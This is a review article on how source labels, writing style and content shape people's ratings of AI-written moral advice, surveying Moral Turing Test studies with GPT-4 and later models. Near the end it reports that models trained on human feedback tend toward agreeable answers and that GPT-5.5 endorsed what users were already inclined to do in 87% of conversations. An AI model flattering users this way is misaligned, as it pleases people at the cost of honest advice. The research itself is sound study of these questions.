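# How source labels and writing style affect people's ratings of AI moral advice

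## The question and the ways of testing it

Research on AI moral advice examines how people judge ethical reasoning written by a machine. The machine is usually a language model, an AI system that learns from text and writes answers to prompts. Several of the best-known studies use OpenAI's GPT-4. Experimenters show people a moral question with one or more written answers, and ask them to rate the answers, choose between them or guess who wrote them. Readers who do not know the source often rate the machine's text as highly as a human's, or higher, but they rate it lower relative to the human text once they know. It is much less clear how far these ratings reflect the reasoning, the prose or the reader's idea of the author.

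Take an everyday case. A man is looking after his sister's cat while she is on holiday. He leaves a window open, the cat gets out, and some hours later it comes home looking fine. Should he tell her? Here are two answers, both invented for illustration:

> Yes, tell her. It's her cat, she'd want to know. It could be hurt somewhere you can't see. And if a neighbour tells her first she'll trust you less.

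> Yes, you should tell her. The cat is hers, and she would want to know what happened while it was in your care. It may also have an injury that is not yet visible. If she heard about it from a neighbour first, she would trust you less.

Both answers give the same verdict and the same three reasons, in the same order. Suppose a hundred readers rate them and the second comes out ahead. Since the reasons are the same, those readers must have liked the prose, or pictured a more careful author and given the answer credit for that. Now suppose a language model wrote the second answer and a student wrote the first. If the experimenter reported a preference for the machine's moral reasoning, the ratings would be accurate but that description of them would be wrong. Real pairs of answers tend to differ in their reasons as well as their wording, and a single rating covers both.

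### Why researchers ask for ratings

Moral questions, unlike sums, seldom have an answer key that everyone accepts. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) give the usual justification for relying on people's ratings, which is that human judgement is the best stand-in available when there is no ground truth about the right moral response. They think it is fairly reliable, particularly for cases with a clear moral direction. But human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and the online panels that supply most raters now contain many answers that are fraudulent or written by an AI system. The estimates they cite for compromised responses run from 30% to 90%, a range so wide that the true rate is largely unknown.

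The alternatives to human ratings also have problems. A researcher can have a second language model do the marking, but must first establish that it is good at spotting what matters morally, which is the ability being tested. Kilov and colleagues compare this to students marking each other's homework. They instead propose adding irrelevant details to 1,000 moral cases and checking whether a model still picks out the same morally relevant features. This needs no rater, but it tests only for stability, and a model can be consistently wrong. Their argument therefore has to start from earlier work in which models did well on cases without the added details. That work includes a rating experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, so the argument still relies partly on human ratings.

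*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a different complaint. It argues that people's values vary, so a method that treats one set of human judgements as the truth will not carry over to an AI system meant to serve people who disagree.

This question matters for more than scoring chatbots fairly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently many people expected machine moral understanding to require either a moral theory programmed by hand or values learned from people's observed choices. The first approach is difficult because nobody has managed to write human values down completely. Language models learned from vast amounts of human text, then from human feedback, and began to produce at least passable moral reasoning. One can therefore argue that an AI system could grasp human values better than people can state them.

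People may recognise a good answer to a hard question even if they could not write one, so their ratings can be evidence for this claim. But ratings are evidence only to the extent that they depend on what the answer says. If readers respond mainly to fluent prose, a model trained on their preferences will get high ratings whether or not it has understood anything.

Even ratings that followed the reasoning perfectly would assess only a model's answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a roadmap by Haas and colleagues for testing moral competence, and warns that good answers in moral scenarios do not establish the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them in a person. This matters when people rely on a model for decisions such as how to allocate organ transplants, an example given by UAB, the university of one of the roadmap's co-authors.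 They would want to know that the model will keep giving good answers in cases nobody has checked.

### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An observer holds a written conversation with two hidden parties, a person and a computer, and tries to work out which is the computer. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, explains how Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted this game to ethics in 2000. Philosophers do not agree on what morality is, so they are unlikely to agree on whether a machine has it. The Moral Turing Test avoids this disagreement by restricting the conversation to moral questions. If human judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion.

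Some later writers connected the test to the wider problem of value alignment, which is getting AI systems to act in line with human values. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) treats value alignment as a special case of behaving indistinguishably from a human.

Indistinguishability is an odd standard here, though, because a machine that was always fairer and more patient than the person beside it would be easy to pick out, and would fail. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw this problem and suggested a comparative version. The judge receives pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to identity removed, and says whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the judges do not report it as the less moral of the two.

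Aharoni and colleagues adapted both tests to short written passages explaining why an act is or is not wrong. They believed that nobody had systematically run either test before. GPT-4 passed the comparative test because readers rated its passages higher than the human-written ones on most qualities. It failed the original test because readers who knew that a machine had written one passage in each pair could usually tell which one.

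The comparative version fixes one fault but introduces another. It makes the judges' own view of good moral reasoning the standard, so anything that sways them, including good prose, counts towards a pass. The original test doesn't require judges to have such a view, because they only have to identify the machine. An older objection applies to both versions. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that morality is mainly a matter of what an agent does, while the tests measure how well it converses. Stahl doubted that computers of his day could pass at all, because they processed data without capturing its meaning. GPT-4's success in the comparative test does not quite refute him, since it may only mean that readers of short passages need little evidence of meaning before they approve.

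### What goes into a rating

The *content* of an answer is its verdict, reasons and facts, and how it weighs them. Its *style* is its wording, order, tone, polish and needless length. The cat answers differ in style but have nearly the same content.

The word "source" can mean three things. The *actual source* is whoever or whatever wrote the text. The *source label* is what the experimenter tells the reader about who wrote it, truly or falsely. The *believed source* is who or what the reader thinks wrote it. These can differ. For example, a reader may see GPT-4's text under a doctor's name and still suspect that a machine wrote it. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* separates the actual source from the label by comparing patients' reactions to messages with an AI label, a human label or no label, regardless of who wrote them.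 Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, separate the actual source from the believed source. They asked readers to guess the author of each moral judgement, then sorted the readers' agreement once by the true author and once by the guessed author.

Readers still assume a source even if the label is hidden. When Aharoni and colleagues asked their 286 participants who had written the unlabelled passages, most said undergraduates, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved.

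With these terms, a simple model of a rating is a sum:

> rating = content + style + believed source + error

Each term is a number of points on the rating scale. The content term stands for what the content does to this reader's rating, which need not match how good the content is; someone who rejects a correct verdict will mark it down. Error covers mood, slips and private taste, and it averages out over enough readers and texts. The machine's average lead over the human is then:

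> lead = content gap + style gap + believed-source gap

In a blind rating, where readers are told nothing about the author, the last gap, which comes from beliefs about the author, is close to zero as long as readers imagine the same sort of author for both texts. Suppose the machine leads by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale (the figures here are invented). Either content or style could account for the whole lead. The machine's content could also be 0.4 points worse and its style 1.2 points better, in which case the human reasoned better but got the lower rating. Recruiting ten thousand more readers would shrink the error but wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities, because the ratings measure only the combined effect of content and style.

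Showing the same text under two different labels holds content and style constant, so the difference in ratings is the *label effect*, the change that the label alone produces. If some readers distrust the label, the label effect understates how much believing in a machine author changes ratings. Suppose that this belief lowers a text's rating by 0.5 points, and that 90% of readers hold it under the AI label and 30% under the human label. The label effect is then 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.3 points. A small label effect may therefore mean that readers mind machine authorship only a little or that many of them doubt the label, and an experimenter can't tell which without asking readers who they believed wrote the text.

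The sum is a useful simplification, but it breaks down in several places, most plainly over length. Aharoni and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, and its passages still averaged 405 against 324 for the human ones. Only some of the difference is padding. On a robbery at gunpoint, the human writer objected that the robber hurt an innocent man and meant to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 also cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. An editor who cut GPT-4's passage to the human length would have to remove a reason, but leaving it alone keeps whatever advantage length brings by itself. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, because people use word choice to work out what a message means. The cat answers have the same problem. The polished one includes the words "while it was in your care", which a reader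 could fairly take as a fourth reason, an appeal to responsibility, that the terse one lacks.

The terms also affect each other. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, typing errors, length and the word "I" shifted readers' guesses about the source, so a change of style can also change who readers think wrote the answer. That belief may in turn affect how they judge the content. Readers in the study tended to disagree with cost-benefit arguments, possibly, the researchers suggest, because they expected a machine to argue that way. If so, the same sentence would be rated lower when readers attribute it to one author rather than another, so the effects can't simply be added together. Influence can also run the other way, when a reader likes an answer and concludes from this that a human wrote it.

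### What each design can isolate

Persuasion researchers faced the same problem before researchers studying moral advice did. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* distinguishes experiments that hide the source, experiments that reveal it truthfully, and experiments that label the same message as either AI-written or human-written. Research on moral answers has added methods for testing the effects of belief, style and content. The table shows which part of the combined effect each design can measure.

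| Design | What the researchers vary | What it can isolate | What stays mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | The text, with no label | Content and style taken together | How much each contributes; readers' private guesses |
| Source guessing | The text; readers also say who they think wrote it | The link between believed source and rating | Whether belief moved the rating or the rating moved belief |
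| Randomised label | The label, on the same text | Believed source, as far as readers trust the label | Nothing from content or style, unless the label changes how people read |
| Rewritten text | Wording, tone or length, with the reasons held fixed | Style | Reasons that the rewriting adds or drops; changed guesses about the author |
| Content-based scoring | The text, marked point by point against a list of considerations | Content | Gaps in the list; markers who still respond to wording |

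Truthful disclosure, which means showing a true source label, is similar to the third row. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave two groups the same pairs of answers to a newspaper's ethics column, one by the columnist and one by GPT-4, and told only one group who wrote each answer. Readers chose GPT-4's answer 46.8% of the time when they were told the sources and 53.7% when they weren't. Because both groups read identical texts, the difference is a label effect. But readers in the first group saw both labels at once, so their choices alone cannot separate *algorithm aversion*, marking advice down because a machine gave it, from *human favouritism*, marking advice up because a human is said to have given it. An experiment that tests the same text with a human label, an AI label and no label can separate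 the two.

Meincke and colleagues also tried to keep the style constant by giving GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies as an example to follow. They do not claim to have fully succeeded. They write that participants judged the usefulness of the advice together with the way it was written, and they ask later researchers to separate the two.

Content-based scoring replaces the overall impression with a list. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, combining these into a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas, is more detailed, with 10 to 30 criteria for each case, which an automated judge marks as met or unmet. Polish should earn nothing under such a scheme, but the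 wording of the criteria can affect the score. Zhu and Lazar took pairs of criteria that made the same moral point, one written by a philosopher and one by a language model, and applied both to the same response. The response met the philosopher's version less often.

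## Ratings when the source is hidden

Three research teams ran blind comparisons of moral answers written by humans and by OpenAI's models. The first team used answers from philosophy students, the second used answers from ordinary adults and a newspaper ethicist, and the third used answers from the same ethicist and also had GPT-4 imitate his style. GPT-4 clearly beat the students and roughly tied with the ethicist. The way the teams ran these comparisons gives several reasons to doubt that GPT-4's moral reasoning is close to a professional philosopher's, as the results might suggest.

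### GPT-4 against philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues used ten short scenarios. Five describe moral wrongs, such as shooting a dog or robbing a man at gunpoint. The other five describe breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best student answer to each scenario, partly by how much they agreed with it. But the researchers always used GPT-4's first answer. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases such as "in my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

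Readers saw the two answers side by side and compared them on ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. They could also say they had no preference. If a reader picks GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent in six pairs, picks the student's in three and has no preference in one, GPT-4's lead for that reader is three out of a possible ten. The table gives the average leads.

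| Question | GPT-4's average lead, out of a possible 10 |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Reader agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate, emotional, biased | No reliable difference |

Aharoni and colleagues averaged all ten questions into one quality score and reported a large effect in GPT-4's favour (r = 0.64). That statistic mostly reflects how consistently readers favoured GPT-4, which could be high even if they favoured it only slightly. On virtue, GPT-4 led by 1.17, which is close to the lead it would get from a reader who chose GPT-4 five times, the student four times and neither once.

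GPT-4's biggest leads over the students were on intelligence and rationality, while the two were almost level on compassion. The researchers compare GPT-4 to criminal psychopaths, who can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention and who, in a phrase the researchers borrow, "know the words but not the music". GPT-4's lead was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. The researchers suggest this may be because it justified its verdicts on moral wrongs more impartially and with more nuance than the students did.

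The paper's abstract gives the sample as 299 people, but the results cover 286. Of the 363 US adults who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish, which left 299. Another 13 failed an attention check, leaving the 286 used in every test.

After collecting the ratings, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked readers to identify it. The typical reader got seven of the ten pairs right, although the researchers had predicted that readers would do no better than chance. Averaged over the ten pairs, about 71% of guesses were correct, ranging from 58% for the pair about setting a fire to 82% for the pair about trying on a shirt in a store. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* gives the success rate as about 80% of cases, but 80.1% is the share of readers who were right more than half the time.

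Given a list of differences that might have given GPT-4 away, 70% of readers ticked word choice and 70% ticked length. Fewer ticked how emotional the answer was (58%), how rational it was (48%) or the variety of its reasons (40%). These answers are weak evidence, since readers gave them after learning that a machine was involved and may have been explaining a hunch. Aharoni and colleagues also suspect that quality was a clue. Readers may have attributed an answer to the computer because they had just marked it as the more intelligent one. Neither education nor recent experience with language models predicted who guessed well.

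Readers gave their ratings before learning the source, when only seven of them suspected a machine, so beliefs about the author can explain very little of GPT-4's lead. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the lead to style.

### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. The first used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by the model and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small.

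The second study compared GPT-4o with a much stronger adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from the column and asked 900 people to rate the advice. The raters again scored GPT-4o higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness and thoughtfulness, and also on accuracy. Maximilian Maier, who studies biases in the moral decisions of language models, told PsyPost that GPT-4o's lead was slight.

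Reports differ on how the answers were rated for nuance. According to The Decoder, nuance was the only quality on which GPT-4o and Appiah did not differ significantly. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, apparently describing the same research, says that readers found the models' answers "even nuanced" by comparison with Appiah's. The Decoder is probably right, because it goes through the measures and identifies nuance as the exception, while the magazine mentions it only in passing. Nuance is arguably the rating closest to the careful weighing of considerations that people want from an ethicist, so if GPT-4o had won by weighing them better, one would expect it to lead on nuance too.

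Dillion and colleagues also analysed the wording. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which could explain part of its higher ratings but not all of them. The rest is not necessarily due to better content, because counting moral and positive words measures only two features of style, and readers may also have responded to sentence length or the order of the points. Moral words can convey reasons as well as tone.

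In both studies participants often recognised the AI's text, so the models failed the original Moral Turing Test, although they passed the comparative one. GPT-4 had the same results against the students.

### The same ethicist, with style and length matched

Meincke and colleagues began with a pilot study in the autumn of 2023 that also used Appiah's column. Its design, described in an earlier working paper, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, removed some of GPT-4's possible advantages. The 20 dilemmas came from columns published between May and August 2023, and the version of GPT-4 used was trained on text only up to September 2021, so it could not have seen Appiah's replies. The researchers gave it one of his other replies to imitate, told it to write in the first person, and adjusted their instructions until the format matched. Its answers averaged 323 words,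 and his 343. The researchers generated one answer to each dilemma and did not screen the answers for quality.

Three groups judged the advice:

- 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys;
- 69 MBA students at Wharton, the business school where the researchers work; and
- a panel of 18 experts, made up of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, of whom 17 responded.

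Some members of each group saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers together and chose the more useful one. Nobody was told where the advice came from.

| Group | Average usefulness, Appiah | Average usefulness, GPT-4 | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |

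Raters found the advice from GPT-4 and from the columnist Appiah about equally useful. After adjusting for differences between raters and between dilemmas, Meincke and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 led by 0.11 points, or d = 0.08, where d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The 95% interval runs from a 0.26-point lead for Appiah to a 0.48-point lead for GPT-4, so a large advantage for Appiah is unlikely, but a moderate one for GPT-4 is possible.

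Participants chose GPT-4's answer slightly more often, 57% of the time overall. Asking people to choose is probably more sensitive than asking them to rate usefulness, because strict and generous raters can give very different marks and still agree about which answer is better. Even so, the interval for a typical reader and dilemma runs from just over 50% to about 64%, and most of the preference came from laypeople. In the main experiment that followed, laypeople who saw no labels chose GPT-4's answer 53.7% of the time, less often than laypeople in the pilot.

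The expert result is less certain than the headline suggests, because only 11 experts made choices, about ten each. They chose GPT-4 in 61 of 110 cases. Meincke and colleagues give an interval of 0.51 to 3.00 for the odds, which means a typical expert might choose GPT-4 anywhere between a third and three-quarters of the time. Experts could clearly prefer either Appiah or GPT-4, and a panel of this size could easily miss it. The other six experts rated usefulness, but six are too few to show that the profession as a whole would see no difference.

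The blinding was also imperfect. Some students and experts emailed the researchers that they suspected AI had written some of the advice, and Terwiesch and Meincke think that most had worked out the design by the end. Almost all the experts said they found it hard to tell which answers were the machine's. If so, they would have suspected Appiah's answers nearly as often as GPT-4's, which would add noise to the comparison more than bias it.

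### From preferred advice to better reasoning

Christian Terwiesch, who co-wrote the pilot study, told Knowledge at Wharton that it tested whether GPT-4 could produce advice that readers judged useful, and that in his opinion AI has no moral capabilities. Many readers of such studies will still want to infer that if people who can't see the label prefer the machine's answers, its reasoning is at least as good as the human's.

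GPT-4's lead seems to shrink as its opponents improve, as one would expect if the ratings followed the quality of the reasoning. But the studies also differed in other ways. Dillion's team and Meincke's team both compared a model with the columnist Appiah, and GPT-4o led on most ratings in the first study while GPT-4 tied with him in the second. Dillion's team used a newer model, different dilemmas and different questions. Meincke's team had its model copy Appiah's style, which may have removed something that readers like about a chatbot's usual prose. The two results don't show how much each difference contributed.

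The comparison with students is weak evidence about human moral reasoning at its best. Aharoni and colleagues chose the best of 68 answers, which ruled out careless ones, but the writers were still beginners producing a few sentences for a survey. People often have more reasons than they bother to write down, whereas a language model readily writes a full paragraph. Kilov and colleagues set a similar standard when they compared six models with 22 people recruited online. A win in such a comparison shows that a model's written answers beat what ordinary people write when little is at stake, but not that those people would reason worse if the problem were their own.

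The study also used only ten pairs of passages. All 286 readers saw the same ten GPT-4 answers, and the statistical tests treat the readers as the sample. The results are therefore good evidence that another 286 readers would prefer the same passages, but much weaker evidence that readers would prefer GPT-4 on ten new scenarios, or even with ten new answers to the old ones, since its output varies between attempts. Aharoni and colleagues themselves recommend sampling several answers from several models. Some of their scenarios are also easy. Hardly anyone needs help deciding whether armed robbery is wrong, so such cases test how well a writer explains a verdict that readers already share. The other two teams used harder dilemmas from the column's letters, and more of them, 20 in one study and 50 in the other.

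Another problem with Dillion's result is that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the columns used to test it. Meincke and colleagues point out that the period covered by its training data overlaps at least partly with the dilemmas. If that data included Appiah's replies, GPT-4o could have reused his reasons, which would help it to equal him. This explains less clearly how it beat him, unless readers preferred his reasons in GPT-4o's words, in which case the lead would be due to style. The pilot avoided this problem by using later columns, although Terwiesch told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*) that GPT-4 had been trained on many of Appiah's earlier ones, so it had probably picked up some of his way of reasoning as well as his style.

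Appiah wrote for newspaper readers, so his column had to interest people who don't share the letter writer's problem. The sample reply the researchers gave GPT-4 concerns a couple who plan to leave money only to children who marry within the Jewish faith. Appiah spends his first paragraph on what Jewish law says about inheritance, and only then asks whether the plan is wise or decent. Subscribers may like that first paragraph best, but a rater deciding which answer is more useful to the family could reasonably consider it a digression. Terwiesch and Meincke accept that they tested the column and not Appiah's ability to advise someone in person. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, found a similar preference using ten well-known advice columns, and the same reservation applies.

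Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to relying on the raters' judgement. He told Scientific American that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that it would be a mistake to trust the average of many such readings over Appiah's judgement. This objection has some force against the 900 online raters but less against the pilot's experts, who spent a median of more than half an hour on the task. However, there were too few experts to settle the matter.

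GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer than the students', so part of its lead over them could come from length alone. In the pilot, laypeople chose GPT-4's answers more often than Appiah's even though GPT-4's were slightly shorter on average, so length can't fully explain these results. But the pilot doesn't show how large GPT-4's lead over the students would have been if their answers had been equally long.

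Terwiesch and Meincke also suggest that any blind rating of a chatbot may favour it because its answers are agreeable. Developers train these models partly on human feedback, which probably favours agreeable answers over controversial ones. Averaging people's ratings also favours such answers. A model that has learned to please raters therefore has an advantage even if its reasoning is mediocre. Yet good moral advice is sometimes unwelcome, and they suggest that a person might be better served by two conflicting answers, one rated 1 out of 7 and the other rated 7, than by a single answer that everybody rates 5.

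One of GPT-4's answers in the pilot shows what an overall rating can miss. A man has let his spouse believe for years that he is a consultant, but he actually receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund, and he asks whether to tell the truth. GPT-4 recommends honesty, describes the secret as a breach of trust, and ends by reassuring him that his spouse loves him for who he is. It also argues that the spouse, an overworked doctor, might have chosen to work less if they had known there was a safety net. But the man wrote that he had repeatedly assured his spouse that they didn't need to work because his income was secure. The argument can perhaps be repaired, since a trust fund is safer than a consultant's earnings, but GPT-4 never addresses what he wrote. A rater could easily find the answer warm and sensible and give it a 5 without noticing this problem.

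### Newer models

These three sets of comparisons used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all released by 2024. Later models may well reason better and may also write in ways that readers like more, so the old margins are a poor guide to current ones, which could be larger or smaller.

Zhu and Lazar asked newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the considerations that a good moral analysis should cover, and found that the best lists captured up to 89% of what philosophers had listed. This is evidence about content, and the study did not measure reader preferences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) uses blind ratings from people who give advice for a living, such as teachers and counsellors, which partly answers Marcus's worry about casual raters. However, it covers advice on everyday well-being, and the human advice in its comparison comes from posts on the discussion site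 Reddit.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision closer to a moral question in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it in a live chat with GPT-5.5, and others with another participant. People rated GPT-5.5 as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human partners, and rated its advice as better (d = 0.89). These gaps are about ten times the pilot's d of 0.08.

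Maier and colleagues, however, told everyone whether they would be talking to an AI or a person, so their study does not repeat the blind studies with a better model. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they had, but the main differences in ratings remained when the researchers counted only those people. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no training in ethics, and they wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, compared with 525 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them tended to see that adviser as less manipulative, whether it was a human or an AI. GPT-5.5's high ratings could therefore be due in large part to how much it wrote and how readily it agreed.

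## Whether readers recognise AI text, and how their guesses colour agreement

Aharoni and colleagues asked readers to guess the source only after they had given their ratings, so the guesses could not have affected the ratings. Garcia and colleagues asked for a guess and a moral judgement together for each answer, which let them check whether people agree less with an answer when they think a machine wrote it.

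### Sixty scenarios and a paid guess

The 60 scenarios come from a set that moral psychologists have used since 2004. Some have no moral stakes, such as deciding whether to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. The "impersonal" dilemmas involve harm at a distance, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The "personal" dilemmas involve direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

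Thirty people answered the scenarios with a yes or no and a written justification. The researchers also gave each scenario 30 times to each of two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003. They discarded answers without a definite yes or no, which left 3,542 answers in the set that mixed human and davinci-002 text and 3,420 in the davinci-003 set.

Another 230 people, recruited online and mostly living in the UK, then judged the answers. Each read about 46 answers, roughly half of them written by an AI. For each answer, they said whether they thought a human or an AI wrote it, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. An answer scored 1 if the reader agreed with both, 0.5 if they agreed with only one, and 0 if they agreed with neither. Readers knew from the start that some answers came from an AI, and they earned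 a bonus of 5 cents for each correct guess about who wrote an answer.

Readers named the right source 64% of the time in the davinci-002 set and 71% in the davinci-003 set, where guessing would give 50%. The effect sizes are large (d = 1.19 and 1.59), but they mainly show how consistently readers beat chance, and the average reader still got about three in ten wrong in the davinci-003 set. Davinci-003, the newer model, was easier to spot, and the researchers describe its answers as more pedantic and repetitive. Readers also spotted it more often in moral scenarios than in non-moral ones (d of about 0.56), while the type of scenario made no reliable difference with davinci-002.

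### Agreement by actual source and by believed source

The table shows which side readers in the study by Garcia and colleagues agreed with more, by actual and by believed source, and the standardised size of the gap.

| Scenarios | Sorted by actual source | Sorted by believed source |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral, both models | Human ahead (d = 0.58) | "Human" ahead (d = 0.67) |
| Impersonal, both models | No reliable difference (d = 0.19) | "Human" ahead (d = 0.31) |
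| Personal, both models | AI ahead (d = 0.49) | "Human" ahead (d = 0.50) |
| Personal, davinci-002 only | No reliable difference (d = 0.31) | "Human" ahead (d = 0.84) |
| Personal, davinci-003 only | AI ahead (d = 0.67) | No reliable difference (d = 0.11) |

In the personal dilemmas, with both models pooled, readers agreed more with answers written by AI and also with answers they believed were written by humans. The researchers call this an authorship paradox and interpret it to mean that people appreciate the AI's moral reasoning but refuse to credit the AI with it.

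The last two rows of the table weaken that reading. The preference for AI answers is reliable only with davinci-003, and the preference for answers readers thought were human is reliable only with davinci-002. Different people judged the two sets, so neither group clearly showed both halves of the paradox. The davinci-002 readers may have had a modest preference for AI answers that the study was too small to confirm. The missing belief gap with davinci-003 is harder to attribute to a small sample, because the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real gap and no gap, favours no gap by about six to one.

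Davinci-003's higher agreement ratings may also have little to do with its reasoning. In personal dilemmas, it endorsed the harmful act less often than the human writers did. If most readers also reject acts such as pushing a man off a bridge, its verdicts alone would earn it more agreement. Garcia and colleagues suggest instead that readers value deliberate reasoning when a dilemma leaves them torn. Their score averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification, so it can't show which explanation is right.

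### What gave the machine away

Readers tended to think a human had written an answer if it was short, contained a typing error or used the first person. The next table shows how much each cue affected readers' guesses and their agreement. The agreement figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), *The Moral Turing Test*.

| Cue | Effect on the guess, davinci-002 | Effect on the guess, davinci-003 | Effect on agreement, davinci-002 | Effect on agreement, davinci-003 |
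|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.25 | 1.80 | 0.05 (not reliable) | 0.08 (not reliable) |
| Typing errors | 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.12 (not reliable) | 0.02 (not reliable) |
| First-person words | 1.04 | 1.68 | 0.12 (not reliable) | 0.31 (not reliable) |

Length, typing errors and first-person words all strongly predicted readers' guesses but hardly predicted agreement. For length and typing errors, the Bayes factors favour no effect on agreement by between six and eight to one. The evidence for first-person words is less clear. It is evenly balanced for davinci-003, but in a third set of answers, which the researchers had rewritten to look human, first-person words did predict agreement (d = 0.37).

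These correlations compare answers that happened to differ in length. A longer answer may gain agreement by including an extra reason and lose as much by being tedious. Length could therefore still affect agreement when the reasons stay the same.

To find which individual words mattered, the researchers also trained a program to predict the true source, the reader's guess and the reader's agreement from the words in each justification. They then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the words that led to it. The word "appropriate" was a strong sign of a machine, because the scenarios ask "Is it appropriate to…?" and the models often repeated the question before answering it. Asked about leaving an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather seats, davinci-003 began by saying that it was not appropriate to leave him there to preserve the upholstery, which few people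 would write. Readers noticed this habit and also took "additionally" and "reason" as signs of a machine.

Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. Readers may be reacting to the action being defended rather than to the words themselves. The cost-benefit words cluster in the personal dilemmas, where a justification that mentions saving lives is often defending a killing, and a reader who rejects the killing will disagree whoever wrote it. In the 2024 version, a classifier working from the justifications predicted agreement with only 63% accuracy, so the words also leave most of the variation in agreement unexplained.

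In the rewritten set, readers also treated cost-benefit language as a sign of AI. They were partly right, since the machine's text did use it often. But the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and davinci-003 was less willing in the personal dilemmas. The 2024 version had described the models as much more utilitarian than people, meaning readier to judge an act by its total consequences, but the published paper drops this claim. Readers seem to have expected machines to reason this way about killing, as the researchers originally did.

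### Rewriting the answers to look human

To make the AI text harder to recognise, Garcia and colleagues had davinci-003 rewrite all the davinci-002 justifications. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, avoid abstract concepts, and write one or two short sentences of under 120 characters with an occasional spelling mistake. They also gave it three real human answers as examples. The model misspelled so many words that the researchers had to correct some of them. The final justifications matched the human answers in length and typing errors.

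Another 77 readers judged this set and identified the source less than 60% of the time, which was still reliably better than chance (d = 0.93). Length no longer helped them, but first-person words still predicted their guesses about as strongly as before (d = 1.09). The 2024 version of the paper reports that typing errors had no reliable effect on guesses in the rewritten set, but the published version reports a moderate effect (d = 0.41), even though human and AI answers now contained equally many errors.

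Readers still agreed more with answers they believed to be human (d = 0.40). The researchers conclude that the rewriting had no substantial effect on this gap. But their direct comparison of the original and rewritten sets gave a Bayes factor of 1.05, which means the data fit a change in the gap about as well as no change.

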